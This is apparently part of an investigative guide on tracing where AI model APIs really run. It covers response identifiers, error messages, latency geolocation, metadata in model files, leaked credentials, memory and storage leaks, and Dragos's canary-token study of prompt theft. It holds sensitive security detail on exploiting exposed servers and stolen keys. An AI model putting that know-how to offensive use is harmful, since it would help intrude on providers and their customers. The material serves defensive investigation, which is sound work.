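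A change of code is weak evidence that the provider has changed. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, held the same 25-turn conversation five times with GPT-4o through each of ten commercial routers. OpenAI's own service returned a single code, while eight of the routers returned more than one, and one returned four. The researchers treat extra codes as a possible sign that a router silently switched models. But in *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports getting two codes from four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, presumably because OpenAI was running machines with different configurations at the same time. A router that passed requests to OpenAI without switching models could have shown the same pattern.

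### Error messages

Errors often reveal more than successful answers, because developers may write them for the system's operator. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* gives an example. If a customer requests certain Claude models by their basic name, Bedrock rejects the request with a message to use an "inference profile", Amazon's term for a setting that spreads requests over several regions. The message also includes the model's name in Bedrock's format, which begins with "anthropic." and ends with a version number. A reseller that passed this message on unedited would disclose that it buys from Amazon. An inference profile's name in the message might also reveal a broad geographic area, since these names begin with a prefix such as "us.".

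When a request for a video or other stream reaches the wrong region, Overshoot returns an error that identifies the expected or requested region.

An error message comes from whichever server rejected the request. If a router refuses a request because the customer has run out of credit, the message is evidence about the router's software, and the request may never have reached a provider. Investigators therefore need to know which server generated the message before they draw conclusions about the model's host.

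### How delay limits distance

Headers and error messages can be false, but a signal cannot arrive faster than physics allows. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about two thirds as fast in ordinary optical fibre, or 200 km per millisecond. A round trip covers the distance twice. If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds and *d* the distance in kilometres, then:

d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t

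A round trip of 12 milliseconds therefore puts the responding machine within 1,200 km. The result is a maximum, and the machine could be in the next room. (Radio links and hollow-core fibre carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, so over those the limit would be about 150 km per millisecond.)

Every source of delay other than straight-line distance makes the machine seem farther away, including busy routers, indirect cable routes and the time servers take to reply. Where measurements of the delay between data centres are missing, *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) estimates it as the distance divided by 200 km per millisecond, plus 20 milliseconds for routing and equipment. For two sites 1,000 km apart, that gives 25 milliseconds, only 5 of which are travel. Treating all 25 as travel would give a maximum distance of 5,000 km.

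Investigators measure the delay many times and keep the shortest result. Travel time is fixed but queueing time varies, so the minimum contains the least unrelated delay, as *WHEREIS* (2026) explains. An average would give a looser limit on distance that changed with traffic. *WHEREIS* also notes that the method is much more reliable for finding the right country than a precise location.

Researchers can tighten the limit by assuming that cables never run perfectly straight. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) uses four ninths of the speed of light, or about 67 km per millisecond of round trip. The 12-millisecond machine would then be within 800 km. This assumption nearly always holds, but it comes from past measurements of the internet, so the looser limit is stronger evidence for accusing a provider of processing data in the wrong country.

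A provider that wants to mislead an investigator can add delay, but this only enlarges the area where the server could be. To appear closer, the provider has to put a machine nearer to where the delay is measured.

### Measuring from several places

One delay measurement places the server within a circle around the investigator's own machine, or vantage point. A measurement from a second vantage point gives another circle, and the server must lie where the two overlap. Suppose a server answers a machine in Frankfurt in 12 milliseconds and one in London in 8. The London delay means the server is within 800 km of London. That rules out Warsaw, which is close enough to Frankfurt at about 900 km but is about 1,450 km from London, while Dublin is close enough to both.

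Ye, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts*, tested how far this narrows the area in practice. Their targets were computers that scan the internet, not AI services, but the geometry is the same. They ran 42 servers in 29 countries for 20 days in August 2026 and timed the exchange when a scanner connected. For each scanner that contacted at least three servers, they calculated the area where it could be. The table gives the radius of a circle with the same area.

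| Servers that measured the scanner | Scanners with a calculated area | Median radius | Radius of 250 km or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 24,098 | 7,442 km | 2% |
| 10 to 19 | 9,838 | 1,039 km | 21% |
| 20 or more | 4,373 | 427 km | 39% |

With three or four vantage points, the typical result was an area larger than any country. Even with 20 or more, the area was often too large to distinguish neighbouring countries in Europe. The rows describe different scanners, so some of the improvement may come from the kind of machine that contacts many servers. A customer trying to locate an AI endpoint can choose the vantage points, which Ye and colleagues could not, and can measure from as many clouds as the budget allows.

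Delay is better at disproving a location than at establishing one, and a single vantage point can be enough to disprove it. Ye and colleagues used delay to check the locations that two commercial databases, MaxMind and IPinfo, gave for 113,655 addresses. At least one database gave an impossible location for 6,852 addresses (6%). MaxMind's free database had 6,175 of these errors and IPinfo had 1,210, with some overlap. The European study applied the same kind of check to 522 measurements of servers that seemed to be in countries without EU-approved data protection, which left 433.

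Those errors also affect surveys of open model servers, which take their country figures from such databases. Customers can use response delays to test a provider's claim about where an endpoint is. If a provider says an endpoint is in Germany but a machine in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the machine that replied is not in Germany.

### Gateways that answer from nearby

The machine that replies may not be the one that runs the model. Many services route customers' requests through a gateway, a server that forwards them to the model. Others use a content delivery network, which has such servers in many cities. Either can complete the opening exchange of a connection, which is the easiest part to time, before anything reaches the model.

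A short delay may show only that a gateway is nearby, while the model runs elsewhere. If a customer in Frankfurt measures a round trip of 2 milliseconds, the gateway that answered can be at most 200 km away. But if it forwards each prompt to a data centre in Virginia, about 6,500 km away, the customer would be wrong to conclude that the contracts stay in or near Germany. *Smaller, Smarter, Closer* (2025) makes the same point in discussing performance, noting that a content delivery network can shorten delays for people far from an AI company's data centres, but the model still runs on the remote machines.

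*GeoFINDR* (2025), which proposes a way to check where rented cloud machines are, concludes that an audit from outside reaches only one server or the cloud's proxy (gateway). It therefore takes measurements from inside the rented machine. A customer renting the machine can do this, but someone who only buys answers from a model can't unless the provider cooperates, as in the delay-based location checks proposed for AI chips.

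Measuring delays from several places can expose some gateways. Content delivery networks often use anycast, a technique in which machines in many places share one internet address and each client reaches a nearby one. If Frankfurt and Singapore both get a reply in 3 milliseconds, the machine that replied must be within 300 km of each city. The cities are about 10,000 km apart, so no single machine could have sent both replies. Ye and colleagues discarded addresses that failed a test of this kind. They also found that for 36% of the scanners measured from 20 or more places, no location fit all the delays, and they give anycast as one likely reason. For an AI endpoint, such a result would show that the address belongs to a distributed network, but the model could be at any of the network's sites or somewhere else entirely.

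A gateway also affects the other clues, because the DNS address and certificate usually belong to it and it can rewrite headers. If it passes on identifiers and error messages from the model's own platform unchanged, those are more useful than the address, certificate or headers.

### Timing the model's answer

A customer can try to locate the model rather than the gateway by timing the answer itself, which has to come from the model unless the service has stored an earlier one. But the model takes far longer to produce an answer than the signal takes to travel. If the customer knew that the model needed at least *p* milliseconds of a total delay of *t* milliseconds, the limit on its distance would be 100 × (*t* − *p*) kilometres. Providers seldom publish this minimum, which varies with the chip and the length of the prompt. Without it, the customer has to count the whole delay as travel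 time.

The limit then rules out very little. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the fastest complete answer from the official GPT-4o service took 0.77 seconds. That delay would allow the server to be up to 77,000 km away, almost four times the distance between opposite points on the Earth. Any delay above about 200 milliseconds is consistent with a server anywhere on Earth. The detour to Virginia in the example would add at least 65 milliseconds, which ordinary variations in the model's speed could easily hide.

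Measuring only the time to the first word reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *WANSpec* (2026) reports this delay for requests sent from seven AWS regions to Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock in six regions, with 40 requests every 15 minutes over three days. Queues in some regions were so long that a region on another continent could answer sooner than a closer one. An investigator who assumed that faster regions were closer would have got the order wrong.

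*HACO* (Li and Du, 2026) points out that the serving location can also change between requests, on a single cloud platform as well as through a router. Taking the minimum of many delay measurements works only if they all come from the same machine. If one request in 50 goes to a nearby data centre, the minimum delay comes from that request and doesn't show where the other 49 went.

Irregular delays can suggest that a service switches between systems. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared 24 models sold through shadow APIs with the official versions on two sets of exam questions. In several cases, delays varied more than twice as much as on the official service. This happened only with Gemini and DeepSeek models, not with GPT models. The group suspects changing suppliers or repeated attempts, but says the pattern doesn't identify the system behind the service.

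Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their ten routers. On mathematics questions, the least stable router's delays varied, relative to their average, about 1.7 times as much as those of OpenAI's own service. Model switching could explain this, but so could an overloaded router or a poor network connection. Another router was consistently faster than OpenAI, and its fastest answer took 0.44 seconds. A router that forwarded every request to the OpenAI endpoint the researchers measured would normally be slower, because it adds a stop. The faster router may have used another host, such as Azure, or a different model, or it may have reached OpenAI at quieter times. Lin and colleagues measured from only one location, so their figures can't show where either router sent its requests.

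## Data left behind in model files, memory and storage

Headers and delays can be observed only while a service is answering, but traces left in model files and storage last much longer. A published model may still contain the name of the machine it was trained on, and an unsecured storage folder may hold months of chat logs. Before using such a trace, an investigator has to work out which machine it describes, because a model can pass through several machines and companies before a customer uses it.

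### What published model files contain

People who release open models usually upload them to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and training data. A release is a folder with the model's weights (its learned parameters) and some smaller files. Software generates most of the smaller files, so the uploader may never have looked inside them.

A model's config.json file describes its structure so that other programs can load it. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for training and running models, has often added to this file the name or folder from which it loaded the model. If that was a folder on the developer's machine, the released file includes its path. A path such as /home/jmeier/hartley/base-model (an invented example) would suggest a user name and a client. A path under /home/ec2-user/SageMaker would suggest Amazon's SageMaker service, whose notebooks normally keep their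 files there.

Transformers can also save a training run's settings, including the folders for results and logs, in a file called training_args.bin. For years, the log folder's default name ended with the date, the time and the training machine's host name (its name on the network). A related file, trainer_state.json, may give the full path of the best checkpoint, a copy of the model from partway through training. Opening training_args.bin can be unsafe because it uses Python's pickle format, which can run hidden code when a program loads the file.

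Host names also appear in the logs of TensorBoard, a program that draws graphs of training progress. By default, PyTorch, the most common software for training models, puts the host name in the name of the log folder, and the log files inside repeat it. Some host names reveal a lot about where the training ran. Amazon's cloud normally names a machine after its private network address, and the full name may include the region, as in ip-10-0-3-17.eu-west-1.compute.internal. Full names in Google's cloud can include the customer's project. A Docker container's default host name is a random-looking string of 12 characters, which shows little except that the training ran in a container.

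Model weights are often stored in the safetensors format. Each file starts with a header that lists the name, number format and shape of every block of numbers, and the header can also hold free-text notes. The Transformers library adds only a short note about the software framework, but some other programs add far more. For example, Kohya's training scripts, which many hobbyists use to adapt image generators, by default record when training started and the names of the folders that held the training images.

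Ollama uses the GGUF format, which has optional fields for the model's author, its source address and the person who compressed it. The compression tool in llama.cpp, another free inference engine, can add the location of the sample text it used to decide which weights need the most precision. A volunteer known as bartowski publishes widely used GGUF versions of open models. The metadata in the Llama 3.1 files includes the folder names /models_out and /training_dir, which come from the volunteer's machine.

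GGUF files can also carry data after the weights, where inference engines don't read it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes two models with a Windows program hidden there. The security company malspark found them, along with three other malicious models, when it scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Someone who read only the headers would have missed the program, as well as any data left there by accident.

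Model releases often come with notebooks and container images. A Jupyter notebook stores both code and its output, and the output stays in the file when the author shares it. The output may include error messages with local paths, or a printout from NVIDIA's monitoring tool showing the GPU type.

A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run. Docker builds images in layers, and if a developer deletes a file in a later layer, the earlier layer still contains it. The image also has a build history, which can include internal addresses and passwords, so Docker's documentation warns developers not to pass secrets as build arguments. Container images are better evidence of the inference engine than training logs, because developers often build them to run the model. They are weak evidence of the host, since anyone can run a public image in almost any cloud.

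### Training place and serving place

Most of this metadata dates from training or conversion, and the model may run somewhere else. In an invented example, Hartley trains a contract model on a rented Amazon machine in Ireland and pays a provider in Texas to serve it. The TensorBoard logs contain "eu-west-1", Amazon's name for its Irish region. Someone who took this as the serving location would conclude that customers' contracts stay in the EU, when they go to Texas.

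A stray path in a model's files could come from any company that handled them, or from a volunteer who converted the model to another format. Several companies may have been involved. For Composer 2, the coding model in Cursor, Moonshot made the base model, Anysphere adapted it and Fireworks AI provided the hosting.

Every copy of a model file contains the same metadata. If 5,000 servers run the same GGUF file, its header can't distinguish between them. A rare file is more useful because it can link servers. If only two servers on the internet have a particular custom model, they probably have the same owner or got the file from the same person.

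Some metadata describes the serving machine because the inference engine generates it there. By default, vLLM lists a model under the name or path used to load it, so a model list may include a folder path from the server. Ollama can return the location of a model's weights, and an example in its documentation has shown a path under /Users, where Macs keep personal folders.

Ollama's model list gives the time each model last changed, with the server's offset from universal time. An offset of minus seven hours would fit Arizona, or California in summer. An offset of zero is weak evidence of location, because many servers use universal time wherever they are.

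If the path in a model's header and the path that the engine reports contain the same unusual user name, the same person probably converted and served the model. The training metadata is reasonable evidence about the serving machine only when the names match like this, and even then the person might use several computers.

### Credentials in training data

A credential, such as a password or access key, lets a program log in to a service. Many credentials belong to a particular cloud account or project, so a leaked one can show which cloud its owner uses. Truffle Security, a security company, searched the public datasets on Hugging Face for credentials (Ayrey, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*). Across 187 million files, it found 221,303 different credentials that still worked. They were in 6,003 datasets, under 1% of the roughly 670,000 it scanned without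 errors.

The scan found 8,557 working keys for Google's cloud, belonging to 3,811 projects. These keys usually come in a small file that includes the project's name in plain text, so anyone with the file can identify the project without logging in. Of 3,343 working keys for Amazon's cloud (AWS), 907 could be used to list the account's storage buckets (large online folders). The bucket names contained words such as "prod", "customer" and "terraform" (a tool for setting up cloud machines). A hypothetical bucket named "hartley-prod-backup" would link a company to AWS and suggest that it kept live business data there.

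Another 11,496 working keys gave access to AI providers, including 1,429 for Gemini, 742 for OpenAI and 26 for Anthropic. The total also includes keys for 174 deployments of Azure OpenAI. An Azure OpenAI key works only with the customer's own address, so a key and address together can identify the customer and its cloud. But they show only that the customer had an account there, and its product may run on another provider's models.

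The main difficulty is working out whose account a credential belongs to. Truffle Security found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, which are access keys for the website. Of those it could trace, about 700 had come from elsewhere, and only 63, or about 8%, had been published by their owner. Every AWS, Google, Azure, Docker or database credential it could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher. Developers build datasets by copying huge amounts of public code and web text, including other people's keys. A Google project name in a dataset is therefore very poor evidence that the dataset's publisher uses Google's cloud.

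Copying also makes one leak look like many, so an investigator who treated each dataset as separate evidence would overcount. Truffle Security found 44% of the credentials in more than one dataset. One key, for the blockchain service Infura, appeared in 1,131 datasets because someone had pasted it into a ChatGPT conversation that later became part of a public collection.

Truffle Security used the keys only to check that they worked and to read summary information such as storage sizes. Logging in with a stranger's key may be illegal, so names that are readable in the leaked file are safer for an investigator to use. The names also last longer, because replacing a leaked key, as Ayrey recommends, stops the old one from working but leaves the project's name in every copy of the file.

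### Memory that still holds earlier data

When a program finishes with part of its memory, it usually marks the space as free without erasing the contents, because erasing takes time. The old contents can then reach the wrong person if another program reads the space before overwriting it. A programming mistake can also make software read past the end of the data it is processing and return whatever is stored next to it.

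An inference engine's memory contains the prompts it is processing and often environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. These commonly include access keys and may include the machine's name or cloud region. NVIDIA's container images also set a variable that gives the version of NVIDIA's GPU software. Leaked memory could therefore reveal facts about the deployment environment.

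In May 2026, Cyera announced a flaw of this kind in Ollama versions before 0.17.1. Anyone who could reach an affected server over the network could exploit it without logging in. The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, lists environment variables, API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations among the data that could leak. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) also lists code and contracts that people had asked a model to review.

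The corrected version came out on February 25, almost ten weeks before Cyera's announcement. But NewMaxx reports that its release notes did not describe it as a security update, so many owners had no reason to install it quickly. Cyera had not confirmed any attacks by May 10, but thefts could easily have gone unnoticed because an attack caused no crash and left no error in the server's log.

Cyera's estimate of 300,000 exposed servers counts those on the public internet, some of which would already have had the corrected version. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* presents the figure as the number at risk from the flaw. Cyera also states that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default, but NVD and Ollama's own documentation give the default as the local computer only.

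Data leaked from a server could identify its owner when an internet scan can't. A system prompt might name the owner, and a key might show which other cloud services the owner uses. Investigators would have to break into the server to get this data, so most legitimate investigations couldn't use it.

GPU memory can also leak data. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits published LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected GPUs did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read data left by another on the same GPU. On one AMD card, the researchers recovered about 181 megabytes of data per question to a model with 7 billion parameters, enough to reconstruct the answer in detail. They did not find the flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs.

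LeftoverLocals is little help in locating a distant model, because the eavesdropper must already be running a program on the same GPU. It is a greater concern for customers who share a GPU with strangers.

In a more recent case, Cloudflare's AI service, Workers AI, could return text from other customers' requests during normal use. This happened from August 27 to September 9, 2026, when the service was running the open model GLM-5.3. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, reports 155 affected answers. All were replies to extremely long prompts.

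Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) explains how a bug in the inference engine SGLang exposed old memory contents. Cloudflare ran the model on two groups of GPUs. One read the prompt and stored intermediate results in memory, and the other used these results to write the answer. To save time, the system overwrote old results without clearing them first, which is common practice. The model accepted up to 1,048,576 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the first group had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the difference before launch and expected SGLang to reject longer prompts, but the mismatch triggered the bug instead.

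A customer who received stray text could have inferred that the service shared memory between customers, and the text might have identified one of them. The text would not have shown which data centre the machines were in. The published account of the incident revealed more about the deployment, including the engine, the two groups of GPUs and the exact size of the memory. That size could have served as a fingerprint while the fault lasted. If a reseller's version of GLM-5.3 had also started to malfunction just above 681,280 tokens, the reseller would probably have been passing requests to Cloudflare.

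### Names that strangers leave on open servers

Anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can add models to it, and the names stay in its model list until someone deletes them. Rapid7 examined these lists in its scan of November 10, 2026, and found signs that strangers had accessed 4,209 of 7,675 open servers (55%). The table lists the main types of signs, as Cornelißen reports them.

| Trace in the model list | Servers |
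|---|---|
| Markers such as "zzvitals-beacon", some of which contain the server's own IP address | 3,091 |
| Models fetched from a bare IP address | 1,817 |
| Models fetched through free tunnels or temporary model stores | 1,721 |
| Names such as "gpt-4o" and "claude-3-opus", probably small models under false names | 1,190 |
| Encoded file paths | 55 |

The rows add up to 7,874, so many servers had more than one type of trace. This is plausible given how quickly visitors arrive. Lenhard reports that Vectoral's decoy servers received their first malicious request within five hours, and within a week were receiving requests from 700 to 1,000 different addresses a day.

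Visitors who test thousands of servers probably put each server's address in the marker's name to keep track of which server they marked. An investigator can use that name to link two addresses. If a marker containing 192.0.2.10 turns up on a server at 198.51.100.7 (both addresses are reserved for examples), the server may have moved to a new address, or its owner may have copied the disk, including the marker, to another machine. Both addresses may also lead to the same server, one directly and the other through a machine that forwards requests.

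An investigator can check whether two addresses lead to the same server by reading both model lists on the same day. If only the newer address responds, the server has probably moved. If both respond and their lists match, including the time each model changed, the addresses lead either to one server or to a server and its copy. If the owner later installs a new model and it appears at both addresses with the same timestamp, they almost certainly lead to the same server. Such checks could also correct surveys that count one computer several times.

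When Ollama fetches a model from a bare IP address, it keeps that address in the model's name. Two servers that list models from the same address have probably had the same visitor, though they may have different owners. As with the similar download attempts on GreyNoise's decoys, the visitor may have been a security researcher, so the address does not prove that an attacker was there. It might even belong to the server owner's model store.

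The encoded paths in the model lists of 55 servers suggest a more serious purpose. They pointed to files with passwords, environment variables and AWS settings and, on ten servers, to Ollama's private key. An AWS settings file often gives a region, so a successful theft could have helped locate the owner's other machines. Ransomfeed notes that Rapid7 only read the model lists and could not tell whether any theft had succeeded. The names resemble attempts to exploit an older flaw that Ollama has since fixed, but Rapid7 did not know which versions the servers were running.

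All these labels can mislead. Some markers from June were still there in November, and by then an address in a marker could have passed to another customer. Anyone with access can also plant a false label, such as a rival company's name or the address of an unrelated server. A clean list is weak evidence that nobody added anything, since visitors can delete what they added. If Rapid7's scan included many decoys, the share of ordinary servers with traces may be lower than 55%.

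### Storage and logs

Disks, like memory, can keep old data. Cloudflare (2026) announced in September that a flaw in its Containers service, which runs customers' packaged programs, could expose data that earlier programs had left on disk. Researchers at the company Accomplish had reported the flaw. Such a leak could include the configuration files and logs that identify an owner, but the person who found the data would first have to work out which earlier customer it came from.

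Many large exposures happen simply because someone makes a storage folder public by mistake. In 2023, a Microsoft AI team shared a link to training data for image recognition that also gave access to other files, 38 terabytes in all. Fortune (2023) reports that they included private keys, passwords and over 30,000 internal messages. The link led to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which was evidence of where the team stored data but did not show where Microsoft ran its models. Any keys to other systems might have revealed more.

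An Amazon storage address usually includes the region, whereas an Azure address normally contains a name the customer chose but no region. Even a precise storage location doesn't establish where the model runs, because companies often keep files in one cloud and pay to use models hosted in another.

One example is the October 2026 exposure of files from 302.ai, an intermediary that gives users access to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. Researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of the company's files, totaling 22.7 terabytes, in a public Azure storage bucket. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some of which contained home addresses and dates of birth. 302.ai took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it, and the researchers found no sign that criminals had copied them.

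Each log contained the prompt, the answer, the model's name, the time, the cost and other metadata. The exposure showed that 302.ai stored customers' conversations in Microsoft's cloud, and which model it recorded for each one. Some logs came from the support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer that used 302.ai, and the manufacturer's own customers may never have heard of 302.ai.

The fields that Cybernews described do not identify the machines that produced the answers. A request logged for Claude could have gone to Anthropic, Amazon or Google, or to another reseller. A request for an open DeepSeek model could have gone to many more providers, since any provider with suitable machines can run one. The model's name, time and cost also do not reveal the country, the inference engine or the chip. 302.ai used Azure for storage, but this hardly narrows the possibilities because it could have sent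 requests from there to any provider.

The remaining metadata might have helped if it included response IDs, since a prefix such as "msg_vrtx_" would point to Google's platform. The costs and times could offer weaker clues. If the cost was what 302.ai paid, an investigator could compare it with providers' price lists, but it may have been what 302.ai charged its customers. If the times showed that Claude kept answering during an outage of Anthropic's own service, some requests had probably gone through another cloud.

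A similar exposure affected Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to models from several companies. 404 Media reports that a security researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because of a mistake in the app's setup on Firebase, Google's platform for mobile apps. The database recorded which model each person had used. As with 302.ai, an outsider could learn where the intermediary kept its records and which models it said it used, but would need other evidence of where those models ran.

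## Tracing requests with planted links and credentials

To find out where a prompt goes, a customer can plant a unique secret in it and wait for someone to use it. Security researchers call such a secret a canary token, and the connection its owner receives when someone uses it is a callback. From July to November 2026, Moore's team at Dragos sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens to widely used AI services. The callbacks exposed thieves, prying resellers and a router that forwarded requests without telling its customers, but they revealed much less about where the models ran.

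### How a planted secret works

Dragos planted AWS access keys, server passwords, unique web links and references to private code repositories, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The German blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) adds unique host names to the list. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the AWS keys worked but belonged to empty accounts. A thief who tried one would log in normally and find nothing to steal.

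Each kind of secret leaves a different record. A planted link leads to the investigator's web server, which logs when someone opened the link, from which address and with what software. When someone uses a planted AWS key, Amazon can log similar details and the action the person tried. A planted password belongs to a test server that records login attempts. A planted host name usually reveals less, because the investigator's DNS server records only the address of the visitor's lookup service, which may belong to an internet provider or to Google.

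A test has five steps:

1. Create a new set of secrets for each prompt and keep the list private.
2. Write a prompt in which the secrets look natural, such as a settings file that the model has to check for mistakes.
3. Choose a route and record it, including the router or reseller, the provider, the model, the privacy settings and the time.
4. Send the prompt once and never use its secrets anywhere else.
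5. Watch the logs for weeks or months, and match each callback to the one request that contained the secret.

Whoever opens a planted link almost certainly got it from the prompt or from a copy, because the links are so hard to guess. If each link ends in 16 random characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits, there are 36^16, or about 8 × 10^24, possible endings. Even with two million links planted, a random guess would have a chance of about 2.5 × 10^-19 of matching one.

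However, the planted links could also leak from the investigator's side. Scanners that watch the public certificate logs could find the host names, unless a wildcard certificate covers them, and security software on the investigator's computer might open the links. To check, the investigator can send some of the prompts to a private server that forwards nothing. Callbacks from those prompts would mean that the leak is on the investigator's side.

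When several companies handle a request, one callback does not show which one leaked it, so investigators have to compare routes. In a hypothetical test, a law firm sends 500 prompts with planted links through a router to provider A, 500 through the same router to provider B, and 500 directly to B. Someone opens about 200 links from each batch sent to B and none from the batch sent to A. If the router had leaked the prompts, A's batch would probably have produced callbacks too. The leak therefore probably came from B or a company that B passes requests to.

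### Three breached providers

Moore published the results on November 19, 2026. Attackers had stolen data from at least three providers, which Dragos did not name. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about its breach until Dragos contacted them. The providers processed the planted prompts alongside real ones, so the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

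In the largest breach, attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys, each of which Dragos had sent only once, to one provider. They captured every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Those requests never reached the GPU, so the attackers must have been copying traffic where it first entered the provider's systems. The callbacks helped locate the theft within the provider's software, even though they came from the attackers' machines.

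The attackers tested some keys within hours. They then listed storage buckets, searched the Amazon services that hold passwords and settings, and tried to add users so they could keep their access. They also tried to create keys for Bedrock, which would have let them run AI models at the victim's expense. Altogether, the planted keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

Canary tokens can also link separate leaks. Someone used the same rented server to exploit secrets from two of the breached providers, and Dragos concluded that one attacker had probably broken into both. But someone who bought the stolen data from two different thieves would leave the same trace. On November 1, the attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing computer defences, to check that the stolen keys still worked. The tool's requests included the names "artex-agent" and "artex-judge-r121".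 Another program could copy those names, just as the key thieves in Google's cloud called their software GrokBot.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR setting. Moore said, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." A provider can keep its promise to store nothing and still have a prompt stolen while processing it.

### Sellers who read the prompts

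Other leaks did not require a break-in. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a marketplace for AI services, which it does not name, where each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered models at low prices, switched on request logging and read the requests they received. The sellers *Dragos* traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, and some of them opened the planted links in a browser.

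One seller, using a Mac on a home broadband connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand, then tested several AWS keys from the same machine. Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, which was forwarding some of its customers' requests to the marketplace without their knowledge.

The record for that key listed only the route Dragos had chosen, but the key was used on a known seller's machine, which suggested that an extra company was on the path. The seller could also have obtained the key from someone who had stolen it from the router. However, the router later told Dragos that it had stopped the forwarding, which effectively confirmed the extra company's involvement.

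The callback from France doesn't show where the model ran. The seller might have run a small model at home or might equally have passed the prompts to a large commercial service. Cornelißen adds that, according to Dragos, some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces relies on stolen access keys. So someone in France could have read a prompt while a well-known provider answered it on machines in another country and charged the owner of a stolen key.

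Dragos also traced about 2,000 paths and found several hundred systems that it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Customers can sometimes detect such additions because most services report how many tokens they processed. If a customer sends 20 tokens and the service reports 1,020, someone has probably added text. Another service that reports the same number of extra tokens might be buying from that seller. But a seller can falsify the count, so a normal count doesn't prove that the prompt was unchanged.

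### A laboratory that opened the links

Between July and October, a Chinese AI laboratory's system opened the links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to the laboratory's models. Among requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", it opened links from about two thirds. The marked requests may have taken routes on which the system saw more of the traffic, because a privacy setting can change which providers a router uses. The two-thirds figure therefore does not show that the system singled out private requests. Moore's report did not name the laboratory. A week later, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cited Reuters as reporting that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company that exposed users' confidential data, even when they had opted out of storage.

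The same system opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American hosting companies reselling the laboratory's models. The callbacks show that at least the links reached the laboratory, even though a customer might choose such a company to keep prompts away from it.

The callbacks do not show who ran the model. An American company might have forwarded whole requests to the laboratory and returned its answers, so that the laboratory, or a cloud company it uses, did the computing. Or the American company might have run the model on its own machines and sent the laboratory copies of the prompts. Both arrangements would produce the same callbacks. An investigator could distinguish them by comparing the identifiers, errors and delays in the American company's service with those in the laboratory's own.

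Later, a program for copying code repositories tried to download the private repositories mentioned in the prompts. It connected from another company's cloud, but only after prompts to the laboratory's models. An investigator with only one callback's address might have suspected the cloud company. Only comparing which models' prompts led to visits connected them to the laboratory.

Another callback came 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, when someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so The Hacker News concludes that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

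That conclusion goes slightly too far, because a log containing only links would have been enough. Visits from six devices also don't necessarily mean that six people clicked, since some chat apps open links automatically to create previews. The timing is still strong evidence that the link was stored. It survived for 24 days and reached people whose devices were apparently in those cities, but the model could have run anywhere.

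### What the companies have confirmed

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (November 22, 2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, and notified all customers who might be affected. It included some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution, so not all of them were necessarily leaking. The company found no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for regular use and checking network paths for requests that providers forward to third parties.

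OpenRouter had not named the removed providers by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*. Cornelißen notes that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether those providers are the three that attackers breached.

*OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that OpenRouter also emailed users to warn them that third parties might have read their prompts to MiniMax's models and the models' answers. Test links had received visits 40 to 130 hours after the requests. If a model had opened the links while writing its answers, the visits would normally have come within minutes, so the delay means that some system had kept the links.

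On November 24, MiniMax explained that its security monitoring had logged links from requests that other companies forwarded to it, and had automatically visited some of those links. Some of the requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). MiniMax has deleted the recorded links and switched off this process on the forwarding paths it has confirmed. It said that it had recorded only links and IP addresses, and had found no evidence that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

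The explanation is plausible because security systems often open links to look for malicious pages. But a log of links can expose privately shared documents, since anyone who has the link to one may be able to open it.

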